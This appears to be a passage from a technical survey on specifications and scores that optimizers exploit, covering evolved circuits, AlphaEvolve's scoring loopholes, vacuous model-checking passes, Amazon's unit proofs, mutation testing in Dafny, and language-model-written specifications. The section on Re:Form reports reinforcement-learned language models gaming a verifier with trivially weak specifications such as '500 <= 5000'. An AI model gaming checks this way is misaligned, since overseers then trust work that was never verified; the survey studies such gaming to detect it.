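In one of the best-known physical examples, from the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He scored every candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulator, and limited it to a patch of 10 by 10 cells with no clock signal. The search succeeded, but some of the cells that the final circuit needed had no wired path to its output, and the same configuration worked less well on a different part of the chip. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects that a digital designer would ignore. Thompson's scoring did not penalize this, because he tested every candidate on the same patch of silicon.

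In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The score depended on the output signal but not on its source. The designers wanted a circuit that generated the signal itself, but some of the evolved circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman and colleagues collected fact-checked anecdotes from researchers whose evolutionary searches had exposed unnoticed bugs or subverted their intentions. They note that such stories rarely fit in a standard scientific paper, because researchers fix the bug and refocus the experiment. These anecdotes show that the problem exists, but nobody knows how common it is.

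### Loopholes in scoring programs

In the AlphaEvolve study, the search produced candidates that exploited artifacts of the scoring, much as a prover can return a literal solution to a badly worded problem. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and describe two cases in enough detail to show how each loophole arose.

Their very first problem asked for a function f that makes

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

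as large as possible. Earlier mathematicians had proved that it cannot exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function at all. It always ended up with some highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score. It is easy to see how numerical integration can go wrong. If a program samples a function at a fixed list of points, a function with a narrow spike at each of them looks large everywhere, although its true integral is tiny. Looking back, the authors would allow only step functions with a fixed step width. For those, a program can compute the integrals as finite sums, with no sampling error to exploit.

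The other case concerns the smallest share of triangles a large graph can have for a given share of all possible edges. A graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, but with two thirds of the edges, at least 2/9 of all triples of vertices must form triangles. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted each graph as a point, with edges on one axis and triangles on the other, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for a smaller area under the lines.

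AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the true minimum. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between two of them passes below it, through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. Halfway between one half and two thirds of the possible edges, for example, the line gives a triangle share of about 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible.

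The repaired scoring program relies on the facts that removing edges never creates triangles and that adding a small share of edges raises the triangle share by at most three times as much. From each point it draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and it counts only the area under all of these lines. At the halfway point above, the two known graphs now give a bound of 0.222. This is too pessimistic, but a bound calculated this way is never too good. Adding more graphs brings the bound down towards the true value, and with this scoring AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. In general, if a scoring program has to approximate, its errors should all count against the solver.

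In both cases the loophole was discovered because the score was better than a theorem allows. On an open problem, a loophole that produced a modest, believable improvement would not be caught this way. Other reported sources of loopholes include checking that a function is positive at only finitely many points and letting a cheap, unreliable language model take part in the evaluation.

A score can also be accurate but measure performance at the wrong scale. On a problem about sums and products modulo a prime, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the expected growth rate for primes near a billion. After analysing the construction, the authors concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would not matter for very large sets, which the problem is about.

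### Designs that nobody can make

In drug design, an optimizer may score molecules by how strongly a program predicts they will bind to a protein. That score doesn't measure whether a chemist can make them. In 2020, Wenhao Gao and Connor Coley used software that plans chemical syntheses to check whether molecules proposed by generative models could be made. On several tasks, models that did well on standard benchmarks proposed unrealistic structures. Steering the models towards simpler molecules helped, but lowered their scores on the original objective.

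Mechanical parts have the same difficulty. The lightest part with a given stiffness may have a closed cavity that no cutting tool can reach. Some 3D printers can build the cavity but leave loose powder trapped inside. "Manufacturable" therefore means little until the designer names a process. Even then the constraint may be too strict. For example, requiring planning software to find a synthesis route may exclude molecules that can be made.

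### Choosing how to score and check

Tolerances are hard to avoid when a program works with rounded numbers, but they need a justification. AlphaEvolve looked for arrangements of equal balls that all touch a central ball without overlapping. The scoring program added up the overlaps, and a total below about $10^{-20}$ was acceptable because known mathematical results then turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. In 11 dimensions this raised the best known number of balls from 592 to 593. For another problem, about sets of points whose averages match those of a whole sphere, the AlphaEvolve paper accepted an error below $10^{-8}$. It left the proof that an exact solution lies nearby to future work, so those sets are very good candidates but not yet certified.

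Exact scoring is slower and gives a search less guidance. On one problem, researchers compared a fast scoring program that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A designer can use both, the fast one to guide the search and the exact one to decide what to accept. Graded scores also help guide a search. When the problem was whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another, the score measured how far each pair was from touching. A count of touching pairs would not have shown how close the other pairs were.

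Recalculating a result with a different method catches errors specific to the first. For a problem about overlapping triangles, areas were computed with a geometry library and then checked by sampling points. For a problem about polynomials, the evaluation was repeated on a finer grid after the search ended. This check is weaker because any mistake in the surrounding code would affect both runs.

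Added constraints can close a known loophole, but they may also exclude good designs. Nearly parallel cylinders almost touch over long distances, so a search for touching cylinders can exploit rounding errors. One such search required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100, which also excluded any genuine arrangement with a contact further out. In a problem about points and lines, only points with whole-number coordinates were allowed, because rounded arithmetic can't reliably tell whether a point lies exactly on a line. Some arrangements of points and lines do not exist on such a grid. When a constraint would exclude good designs, it is worth trying a different score first. In a search for polygons with many equal distances, dividing the error by the square of the shortest side removed the benefit of bunching the corners together without excluding any shape.

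For a physical product, the last check has to be a physical test, because it includes effects that no simulator models. But a test covers only the conditions in which it is run. Thompson's circuit had passed every test on its own patch of the chip. Testing on several chips, at several temperatures and away from other equipment would have shown that both his circuit and the radio depended on their original test conditions.

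### When the unexpected design is right

A surprising result sometimes means that the author's expectation was wrong. One AlphaEvolve problem was to find which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for all polynomials whose roots add up to zero. The authors thought they knew the full set of pairs and tried to confirm it by using AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that ruled out every other pair. The search ruled out less than they expected. For polynomials of degree 5, they believed that one constant could go no lower than 0.6 when the other was 0, but the search found no polynomial that excluded values down to about 0.543.

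When the researchers examined the polynomials, they found a mistake in their own argument. It relied on a case in which all the roots have the same absolute value, but an odd number of real roots with equal absolute values can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. After the study first appeared, another mathematician proved the corrected inequalities. The search alone could not have proved them, since failing to find a counterexample may only mean that the search was too weak.

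A design's appearance is a poor guide to its quality. For the overlapping triangles, AlphaEvolve's irregular arrangements covered less area than the regular baseline construction. But when it packed hexagons into a larger hexagon, its record-breaking arrangement was not fully symmetric, and the mathematician Johann Schellhorn refined it.

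## Detecting specifications that hold for trivial reasons

When a model checker or proof assistant accepts something, it usually returns only a confirmation, which is the same whether the specification holds for the reason its author had in mind or for a trivial one. Unlike an odd-looking design, that confirmation gives people no reason to look again.

A server that never receives a request meets the requirement "every request is eventually acknowledged", because there is nothing to acknowledge. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it often points to a mistake. The engineer may have left the request line unconnected in the model or written an assumption about the clients that rules out every request. Software can find many such cases by making the specification stricter and checking whether it still holds.

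### Replacing part of a formula

In the notation of model checking, the requirement is

$$\mathsf{AG}(req \rightarrow \mathsf{AF}\,ack).$$

As in the arbiter example, G means "at every step" and F means "at some step from now on". A adds "in every possible run". So whenever the system reaches a state with a request, every continuation must include an acknowledgement.

A formula that holds is vacuous if some part of it could be replaced with anything and the formula would still be true. In 1997, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM's Haifa research laboratory published an efficient check for vacuity in a restricted set of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the idea to richer languages.

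Nobody can try every possible replacement, but for a part that occurs only once, one replacement is enough. The right replacement depends on the part's polarity, meaning whether it is under an even or an odd number of negations. An implication "a → b" is the same as "not a, or b", so a is under one negation and b is under none. If the number is even, making the part true less often can never make the formula easier to satisfy, so the hardest replacement is "false"; if the number is odd, it is "true". If the formula still holds after the hardest replacement, it holds after any other.

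For the server, the check goes like this:

1. Check the original formula. If it fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, and the question of vacuity doesn't arise.
2. Take one of the smallest parts, such as *ack*. It stands under no negation, so replace it by "false".
3. Simplify the result. AF false can never hold, because no run reaches a step at which "false" is true. This leaves AG(req → false), which is the same as AG(¬req), "no reachable state has a request".
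4. Check the new formula. If it passes, the system never gets a request, and the original formula held vacuously. If it fails, the model checker returns a run that reaches a request.
5. Do the same with *req*. It stands under one negation, so replace it by "true", which leaves AG AF ack. If this passes, acknowledgements keep coming in every run whether or not anyone makes a request.

It is enough to try the smallest parts. If a larger part makes no difference, then nothing inside it makes a difference either.

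The run from step 4 can be extended into a witness, a run that satisfies the formula non-trivially. Imagine a server with three states: idle, waiting (with a request) and done (with an acknowledgement). It can stay idle indefinitely. AG(¬req) fails, and the counterexample goes from idle to waiting. Because the original formula holds, every continuation of this run reaches an acknowledgement, so the full run idle, waiting, done is a witness. Finding it takes almost no extra computation, since the model checker has to produce the counterexample anyway, and the engineer can read it to see whether the acknowledgement arrives as intended.

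The straightforward method needs at most one extra model-checking run for each part of the formula, which could be slow for long formulas. Kupferman and Vardi had not dealt with practicality, as Purandare and Somenzi point out in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*. They found that thoroughly checking formulas like the one above can add very little to the running time and occasionally takes less time than plain model checking.

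Vacuity is harder to check when a part of the formula occurs several times. In G(on → X on), or "once the light is on, it stays on", the first "on" is implicitly negated and the second is not. The formula holds trivially if you replace both with "true" or both with "false", but it fails if you replace them with a signal that is on at one step and off at the next. The check therefore has to let the replacement vary from step to step. Some tools avoid this by replacing one occurrence at a time, which gives a different notion of vacuity. In "a grant comes now, or the line stays up until a grant comes", the first mention of a grant is redundant because an immediate grant already satisfies the second half. You can detect this redundancy by replacing one occurrence at a time, but not by replacing all of them together.

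Beer and his colleagues also reported that in the first runs on a new hardware design, about one specification in five typically passed vacuously. In their experience, every such pass led to a real fault in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. This was one laboratory's experience with chips in the 1990s, and it covers only first runs, when the model and the formulas are both new. Without a check for vacuity, engineers there would have counted about a fifth of their early specifications as verified when each of them pointed to an unfixed problem.

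The check also detects a synthesized controller that satisfies its specification by making the assumptions false, such as the arbiter that never grants. The specification still holds when its guarantee is replaced with "false", because no run of that arbiter meets the assumptions.

### Formulas that are vacuous in every system

All of this needs a system to check. In reactive synthesis the specification comes first, and the usual sanity check only establishes that at least one controller can satisfy it. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, define vacuity for a specification alone. A formula is inherently vacuous if you can replace one of its parts by an arbitrary signal and get a formula equivalent to the original. One of their examples is

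$$\mathsf{G}(busy \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,grant)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(\neg busy \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,grant).$$

At every step the resource is either busy or not, and in both cases the formula requires an eventual grant. The formula therefore means only that grants must keep occurring, and "busy" has no effect on its meaning. The designer may have wanted a faster grant when the resource is free but left out the timing requirement.

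Another example is less obvious:

$$(\neg busy \wedge (busy\;\mathsf{U}\;ack)) \;\vee\; (busy \wedge ack).$$

Here "busy U ack" means that the resource stays busy until an acknowledgement comes, and that an acknowledgement does come. The first half also requires the resource not to be busy now, so the acknowledgement has to come immediately. The second half requires an immediate acknowledgement too. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to "ack", although whoever wrote it presumably meant to describe some kind of waiting. Fisman and colleagues don't expect designers to write anything this obvious. They argue that the same patterns occur inside longer specifications, where it is hard to keep track of how the signals relate.

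To detect inherent vacuity, a solver looks for a run that satisfies the original formula but violates the version with the arbitrary signal x. If no such run exists, the two are equivalent, and the part that x replaced has no effect. The solver repeats this for each part. The memory it needs grows polynomially with the length of the formula, as it does for checking whether any run satisfies the formula. For controllers that must respond to an environment, the check can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, as synthesis itself can.

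Under a more permissive definition, a formula is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, even if the idle part differs between systems. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose that for each part of the formula, there is a system that satisfies the formula and in which that part matters. These systems can be combined into one that can start in any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every part matters somewhere in it, so the formula isn't vacuous there. This argument requires systems that can have more than one run. Any system with a single run that satisfies "p or q" does so vacuously, because either p is true at the start and q is unnecessary, or the reverse, even though neither part is redundant in general.

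A formula that nothing can satisfy is the extreme case of inherent vacuity, since "false" can stand in for the whole of it.

### Assertions that no execution reaches

Proofs about programs pass for trivial reasons too. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined 169 proofs that Amazon Web Services maintains for a library of C code, more than 20,000 lines in all. Each is a unit proof, which resembles a unit test but covers all inputs up to some size. It sets up arbitrary data, assumes the precondition, calls one function and asserts what should be true afterwards. Amazon checks these proofs with the tool CBMC whenever the code changes. Over about a year, Priya and colleagues moved all 169 to a second tool, SeaHorn, and looked for errors in the specifications.

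Their appendix lists seven errors, six of them in specifications and supporting code. The seventh is in a library function that relies on behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it found no new bugs in the library.

One of the six was an assertion that could never run. The unit proof was for a function that swaps two entries in a priority queue, and a simplified version of the faulty code checks a property only if

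$$a < b-5 \quad\text{and}\quad a \ge b+5.$$

No number meets both conditions, so the program never reached the assertion, the assertion never failed, and the proof succeeded. The author had written "and" instead of "or"; with "or", the condition selects the values outside a window around b.

SeaHorn found the mistake with a simple form of vacuity detection, which checks whether at least one execution reaches each assertion. This amounts to replacing the asserted condition with "false". If the proof still succeeds, no execution reaches the assertion. The same check would also detect an assertion placed after a loop that never ends.

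The faulty condition had been in place for at least two years, even though Amazon's method recommends measuring code coverage, the share of source lines that some execution reaches. The paper's main text says that coverage missed the bug, but according to its appendix, CBMC's coverage report did list the call as not covered and people apparently overlooked it. Such a line is easy to overlook because lines can stay uncovered for legitimate reasons, such as code that is dead in a particular proof, and the report doesn't separate these harmless lines from the rest. Coverage also gives no pass or fail result, whereas an unreachable assertion is nearly always worth investigating.

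Checking whether assertions are reachable is cruder than replacing every part of a formula, and its result depends on how the programmer writes the condition. Suppose a function that looks up a list element fails on every input. If the proof asserts "the call failed, or the index was within the list", every execution reaches the assertion and satisfies it, so SeaHorn reports nothing. If the proof instead asserts that the index was within the list only after checking that the call succeeded, no execution reaches the assertion, and SeaHorn reports it as unreachable. Amazon's unit proof for this function uses the second form.

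### Other proofs that passed too easily

Vacuity detection also led to the discovery of an error it was not designed to find. The library's byte buffers record how many bytes are in use and how many the buffer can hold. A validity condition should have required writable memory for the full capacity, but it required memory only for the bytes in use. An empty buffer with a capacity of 10 and no memory therefore counted as valid. Unit tests couldn't catch the error, because every correct buffer meets the weaker condition.

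In SeaHorn's first model, memory requests always succeeded, and the tool reported that some postconditions were vacuous. When Priya and colleagues changed the model to let requests fail, one unit proof failed, and they traced its counterexample to the validity condition. The change also exposed a helper function that wrongly treated an empty string and an empty byte buffer as different. After the first report, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many related problems.

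Another proof covered too few inputs. It was for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product overflows. The assertion was meant to confirm that the product had overflowed, but it tested whether the *sum* of the two numbers would overflow. To save time, the author had limited the first number to 0 or the largest 64-bit value. With 0, the product never overflows. With the largest value, adding anything above 0 overflows, so the wrong assertion is true whenever the product overflows. Without the restriction, the assertion fails when both numbers are 2³³, for example, because the product overflows but the sum doesn't. SeaHorn didn't need the restriction, and Priya and colleagues got a counterexample when they removed it.

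Amazon's corrected assertion may hold trivially. It uses CBMC's built-in overflow test, but compiling the library for CBMC also replaces the multiplication function with a call to that test. The proof therefore compares the test with itself and, according to Priya and colleagues, checks none of the library's executable code.

The last case involves a stub, a simplified stand-in that makes a proof faster. A hash table stores entries in slots and keeps a count of the entries. Amazon's proofs replaced the function that deletes an entry with a stub that did not reduce the count. The proofs also started from tables whose count could disagree with the number of occupied slots. If a table has three occupied slots but a count of 2, deleting all three entries with the real function would leave the count at −1, which violates the table's validity condition. With the stub, the count never changed, and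 the proof passed. A reachability check would not have caught the error, because the assertion was reachable. Priya and colleagues found it when they replaced the stubs with the real functions.

Vacuity detection found one of the seven errors directly and led indirectly to two more. A different tool, a removed restriction, the real functions and a compiler warning exposed the other four. The detection was also noisy. Compilers sometimes duplicate code, and one copy of an assertion may be unreachable while another works normally, so Priya and colleagues reported a problem only if every copy was unreachable. A worse problem is that compilers delete code that can never run, and may delete a faulty assertion before the verification tool analyzes it. SeaHorn can list the deletions, but most of them have nothing to do with specifications, and the list was too long to act on. Priya and colleagues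 leave this problem open and make no claim about how many errors remain.

### Theorems with contradictory hypotheses

A theorem often has the form "for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)". If no x satisfies both hypotheses, the theorem is true for any conclusion C, and a prover can finish the proof without using C.

One can test whether a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other by replacing its conclusion with "false". In Lean, False has no proof of its own, so proving it from the hypotheses shows that they are contradictory. A single example that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that they are not. The same test works for a program's precondition. Replacing the postcondition with "false" leaves the claim that no input satisfies the precondition, and a solver can search for an input that does.

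The definition of polynomials with odd coefficients in *Formal Conjectures*, which no polynomial satisfied, is a good case for trying both tests. It has the name HasOddCoeffs, and its first version was:

`∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`

Nothing in it limits i to the degree of f. To test it, try to prove the following:

`theorem no_such_polynomial (f : Polynomial ℤ) (h : f.HasOddCoeffs) : False`

To prove it, take i = d + 1, where d is the degree of f. The definition requires the degree-i coefficient of f to be odd, but that coefficient is 0, so the same contradiction arises for every f.

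Once a solver has this lemma, it can prove anything about all polynomials with odd coefficients, including that every one has a real root and that none does. It can also disprove any claim that such a polynomial exists. A faulty definition can therefore produce what looks like a surprising theorem or a surprising counterexample, depending on how the conjecture uses it.

The other test, which is even easier, uses the polynomial 1 + x + x², whose coefficients are all 1. Anyone who wrote this definition would expect it to qualify. It fails the first version at i = 3 but passes the corrected version, which stops at the degree.

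The test lemmas in *Formal Conjectures* are small checks of this kind, and Lean can prove many of them by direct computation. The project also includes easy special cases and known variants of open problems, because a disproof of a known result suggests a mistake in a definition. Automated provers keep trying to prove or disprove statements after they enter the collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. These runs can expose contradictory hypotheses in an "open" conjecture even if nobody wrote a test for them.

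Neither test is certain to give an answer. A prover that fails to derive False may be too weak, and an example may be very hard to find. For some theorems, nobody knows whether an example exists. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Mathematicians have proved that any odd perfect number must be larger than $10^{1500}$, but they have neither found one nor shown that none exist. If none exist, the theorem is vacuous. It is still a sensible theorem, and the mathematicians who proved it knew it might be vacuous.

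### Harmless passes and undetected errors

Engineers also don't mind some vacuous passes. A company may use one list of requirements for several versions of a chip, including one that lacks a feature. A requirement about recovering from a certain error holds vacuously in a design where that error can't occur, which is good news. Ben-David and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to several studies, users of the tools don't regard every vacuous result as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also take a lot of computation to check, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

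This seems to conflict with the 1997 report, in which every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem, even though Shoham Ben-David is an author of both papers. The likely explanation is that later definitions count more passes as vacuous. In the server example, a pass for AG(¬req) means that the model contains no requests, and it is hard to think of a harmless reason for that. A pass for AG AF ack may only mean that the server sends an acknowledgement at regular intervals, which could be what its designers wanted. It makes sense to look first at conditions that never occur, and to record which of the remaining vacuous passes are expected so that new ones are easy to notice.

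More seriously, a specification can avoid vacuity and still be wrong. Suppose two requests arrive one after the other and the server then sends a single acknowledgement. The formula AG(req → AF ack) holds because the acknowledgement comes after both requests. If each client needs its own acknowledgement, the formula is too weak, but it is not vacuous because every part of it affects the verdict.

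A single example can also make a wrong definition look correct. The faulty definition of polynomial growth described earlier excluded every infinite group but admitted the finite ones. It would have passed a test on the smallest group but failed one on the integers. An example typical of the theorem's subject is a better test than the one that is easiest to check.

For the sorting specification that required only ascending order, a vacuity check catches a program that always returns the empty list. The list has no two elements to compare, so the specification still holds if you replace the comparison with "false". The check doesn't catch a program that always returns [7, 8], because 7 and 8 are compared and are in order, which means the pass isn't vacuous. The check also doesn't reveal the specification's weakness if the program under test sorts correctly. To find the weakness, someone has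 to try the specification on a program that it should reject.

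## Testing whether a program specification is strong enough

A program specification should accept correct behaviour and reject wrong behaviour. Lahiri calls the first property soundness and the second completeness. Failures of completeness tend to go unnoticed, so someone has to write wrong programs and see which ones the specification accepts.

### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a program should return the larger of two whole numbers a and b. A natural first specification requires the result r to be at least a and at least b, and the correct program meets it. The table shows four wrong programs run on a = 1 and b = 2, where the right answer is 2.

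| Wrong program | Result | r ≥ a and r ≥ b | r = a or r = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller of a and b | 1 | fails | holds |
| always a | 1 | fails | holds |
| absolute value of a plus absolute value of b | 3 | holds | fails |
| the larger of a and b, plus 1 | 3 | holds | fails |

The specification rejects only two of the four programs. No other input would expose the remaining two, because neither ever returns a number below a or b. With the added condition that r equals a or b, the specification rejects all four. That condition would be just as weak on its own, since it accepts the smaller number. Together, the conditions allow only one result, because a number that equals a or b and is at least as large as both must be the larger.

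This argument shows that the specification of the maximum is strong enough. For a long specification, such an argument is usually not available, and rejecting four wrong programs shows only that the specification rejects those four. If you run the programs instead of verifying them, the choice of inputs also matters. With a = 3 and b = 0, "always a" and the sum of absolute values both return the correct answer, 3, so this input doesn't show that they are wrong.

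Soundness can fail just as easily. If the author writes > instead of ≥, the correct program fails on every input, and the program that adds 1 passes.

### Altering the program and keeping the specification

Mutation testing generates wrong programs automatically. A tool makes a small change to a verified program, such as replacing ≤ with <, and runs the verifier again with the same specification. Testers call the changed program a mutant and say it is killed if verification fails. If verification succeeds, the mutant survives, and the specification may be too weak. Vacuity checks instead change the formula and leave the system unchanged.

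Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) built such a tool for Dafny, called *MutDafny*. They collected 147 kinds of change that mutation tools make in other languages and reduced them to 30 distinct ones that work in Dafny. They also read 1,475 code changes with descriptions that hinted at a bug fix, taken from 112 public repositories, and reversed the fixes. For example, if a programmer had corrected a wrong variable name, the tool should be able to put a wrong one in. Reversing the fixes gave ten more kinds of change, including swapping two arguments of a call and exchanging neighbouring lines.

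From 794 programs, the tool produced 118,458 mutants. The verifier rejected 76,517 and accepted 30,459. The rest were invalid or timed out. Excluding these, each specification ruled out an average of 82% of its program's mutants. Across all mutants pooled together, the rate was only about 72%, because programs with more mutants tended to have a smaller share ruled out.

Many survivors are harmless. If a program for the maximum tests whether a ≥ b, changing the test to a > b changes which number is returned only when the two are equal, so the result is the same. No specification could or should reject this mutant. To find out how common such cases are, Amaral and colleagues examined 284 survivors from 24 randomly selected files, all in methods that had a postcondition. They found that 157 behaved exactly like the original, 77 pointed to weak specifications, and 50 remained unclear. This took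 one person eight hours, and at the same pace, checking all 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take more than 300 hours.

The 77 mutants came from just five weak specifications:

- One was for inserting a value into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so returning the old tree was enough.
- Another was for adding up the common divisors of two numbers, and required only that no common divisor exceed the result. For 12 and 18 the right answer is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, but 7 and 1,000 would also pass.
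- The other three were for comparing two lists, and accepted an empty result, like the specification for common elements that Lahiri describes.

The paper calls these real-world specifications, but language models had written four of the five programs for an earlier study, and other researchers had already found three of the faults. A good test should find known faults again, so the repeats don't count against the method. Still, these examples make it hard to estimate how often the specifications people write for their own projects are weak.

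A killed mutant is not always evidence of a strong specification either. To verify a loop, Dafny needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. A change to the loop can break the invariant even if the final output is still right, and the verifier then rejects the mutant for a reason unrelated to the postcondition.

A weak specification can still get a perfect score. Take the program "if a ≥ b, return a, otherwise return b" with a specification that only requires the result to be at least a and at least b. The tool can change the comparison, replace the condition with "true", swap the variables, insert a minus sign or replace a variable with a constant. Each change either makes no difference or produces a program that returns too small a number on some input, which the specification rejects. The specification therefore rejects every mutant that behaves differently from the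 original, but it would also accept a program that returns the larger number plus 1, because none of the tool's changes adds 1 to the result. Mutation testing covers small changes to the correct program, and a programmer or a language model can make other mistakes.

Another approach is to keep the program and change the specification. Amaral and colleagues describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that tries stronger versions of a specification. If the program still verifies against a stronger version, the original was weaker than it had to be. This would expose the weak specification of the maximum if the tool generated the condition "r equals a or b". IronSpec found two faults in 14 Dafny methods this way.

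### A wallet and 32 faulty copies

The same idea also works by hand. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, specified a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain that pays only if three of its owners have signed. The prover confirmed each of the specification's seven rules in 2 to 49 minutes. He then wrote 32 faulty variants of the wallet and checked that the prover failed to verify any of them. He wanted to test the prover as well as the specification, since a prover with a bug might accept anything.

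One variant makes the payment call twice, and two of the seven rules failed on it. Another omits the check that the three signatures come from different owners, and five rules failed on it while a sixth timed out. A third puts a zero into the data that the owners sign. One rule passed on it, and the other six reached the three-hour limit without a result. Bugrara counted this as a detection, assuming that a proof that takes at least three times as long as usual won't succeed. The assumption is plausible, but a timeout does not establish that the variant violates the rules. Amaral and colleagues leave timeouts out of their score, which seems safer.

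We also learn little from the 32 variants about what the rules leave out. Bugrara lists several omissions, including the wallet's initial set-up, changes to its balance, and re-entrancy, in which the recipient of a payment calls the wallet again before the payment finishes. A wallet whose only mistake was in its initial set-up would satisfy all seven rules. If the same person writes the specification and chooses the mutants, the mutants may have the same gaps as the specification.

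### Specifications written by language models

A language model can easily get a verifier's approval by writing a specification that requires very little of the program. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to add specifications to Dafny programs that had none. After initial training on examples, the models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for writing valid Dafny and for passing the verifier. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the share of outputs the verifier accepted rose from 62.9% to 92.6%, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference rose only from 34.2% to 37.3%. The smallest model also reached an acceptance rate of about 93%, with only 20.7% of its specifications as strong as the reference.

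Some of the promises were facts unrelated to the program, such as "500 <= 5000". For a task to find a princess in a square grid, the reference specification required the returned cell to contain the princess. The specification from the model trained on acceptance alone required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, which is true of every cell.

To counter this, Yan and colleagues added a reward for strength. Write P for preconditions and Q for postconditions. The verifier has to confirm two implications:

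$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{gen}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{gen}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}}).$$

The generated specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and on those inputs its postcondition must imply the reference's. The weak specification of the maximum fails this check because it accepts the larger number plus 1, which the full specification rejects. With the extra reward, the large model's acceptance rate was lower, at 85.9%, but 55.3% of its specifications were at least as strong as the reference.

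As printed, the new specification for the princess grid is not strictly stronger than the reference, although the paper presents it that way. It has one condition for when both coordinates are −1, meaning there is no princess, and another for when neither is. A program that returns (−1, 5) therefore satisfies both conditions whatever the grid contains. This gap is easy to miss, even for people looking for weak specifications.

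The references came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a specification can pass the comparison because the reference was weak. The models also worked from code without a description of its purpose, so a specification inferred from a buggy program may describe the bug accurately. In a small trial with six Python-style bugs, Dafny rejected three of the buggy programs and verified the generated specifications for the other three. On 300 harder programs assembled from several functions, 14.0% of the large model's outputs passed verification and 7.7% were at least as strong as the reference.

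With some verifiers, models often fail to get their output accepted. VeriFast checks C programs that manage memory directly, and needs many annotations besides the precondition and postcondition. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in pilot runs and the best three on all 303 functions. Only 31.4% of the outputs verified, and 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of VeriFast, such as its syntax and its way of reasoning about memory.

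Fan and colleagues also checked by hand whether the models had kept the intended behaviour, and found that they had in 91% of cases for the code and 92% for the preconditions and postconditions. These figures measure whether a model kept to what it was given, which can itself include a weak specification. The paper's example is a function that appends an element to a linked list. Its contract requires a well-formed list as input and guarantees a well-formed list as output, so a function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy it, as with the search tree above. The contract is useful for ruling out memory errors, but it doesn't establish that the function appends anything.

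The best recent results for specifications come from methods that start with a description in words. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, in which a language model splits the description into individual requirements and writes tests for each. Some tests are correct input-output pairs, some are inputs the precondition should exclude, and some are wrong outputs the postcondition should reject. Lean's proof automation checks the specification against each test, and a language model judges the cases the automation can't settle.

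One task is to find the most frequent element of a list. In [1, 2], both numbers occur once, so the description's rule for ties makes 1 the answer, but the first specification also accepted 2. Because VeriSpecGen records which requirement each test belongs to, it could trace the failure to the rule for ties and repair only that part. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 86.6% on the specification-writing part of Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. Across the models tried, it beat simpler methods by up to 31.8 points. The score depends on concrete test cases, so it shows that the specifications handle those cases correctly, but not that they are equivalent to the intended meaning.

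Proving that a program meets its specification is a different skill, and scores for it on Verina are much lower. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, gave models Verina's own specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 produced both for 15.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 for 18.5%. On VeriBench, another Lean set, each model succeeded on one task out of 153. In more than half of the Verina tasks, the program passed its tests but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample, with up to 50 attempts at each. Newer models may do much better. But mutation testing works poorly when proofs are this hard to find, because a failure to prove a mutant correct means little if the model also fails on most of the programs that pass their tests.

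### Measuring specifications against tests

Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. Unlike autoformalization, it starts from a request that is usually incomplete. The user can choose how much to specify. A few tests may be enough for a small script, while critical code may justify a complete specification and a proof.

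Lahiri's approach measures a specification's soundness and completeness without a program. It uses tests that each pair an input with its correct output. The specification is sound for those tests if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, software replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones and counts how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects.

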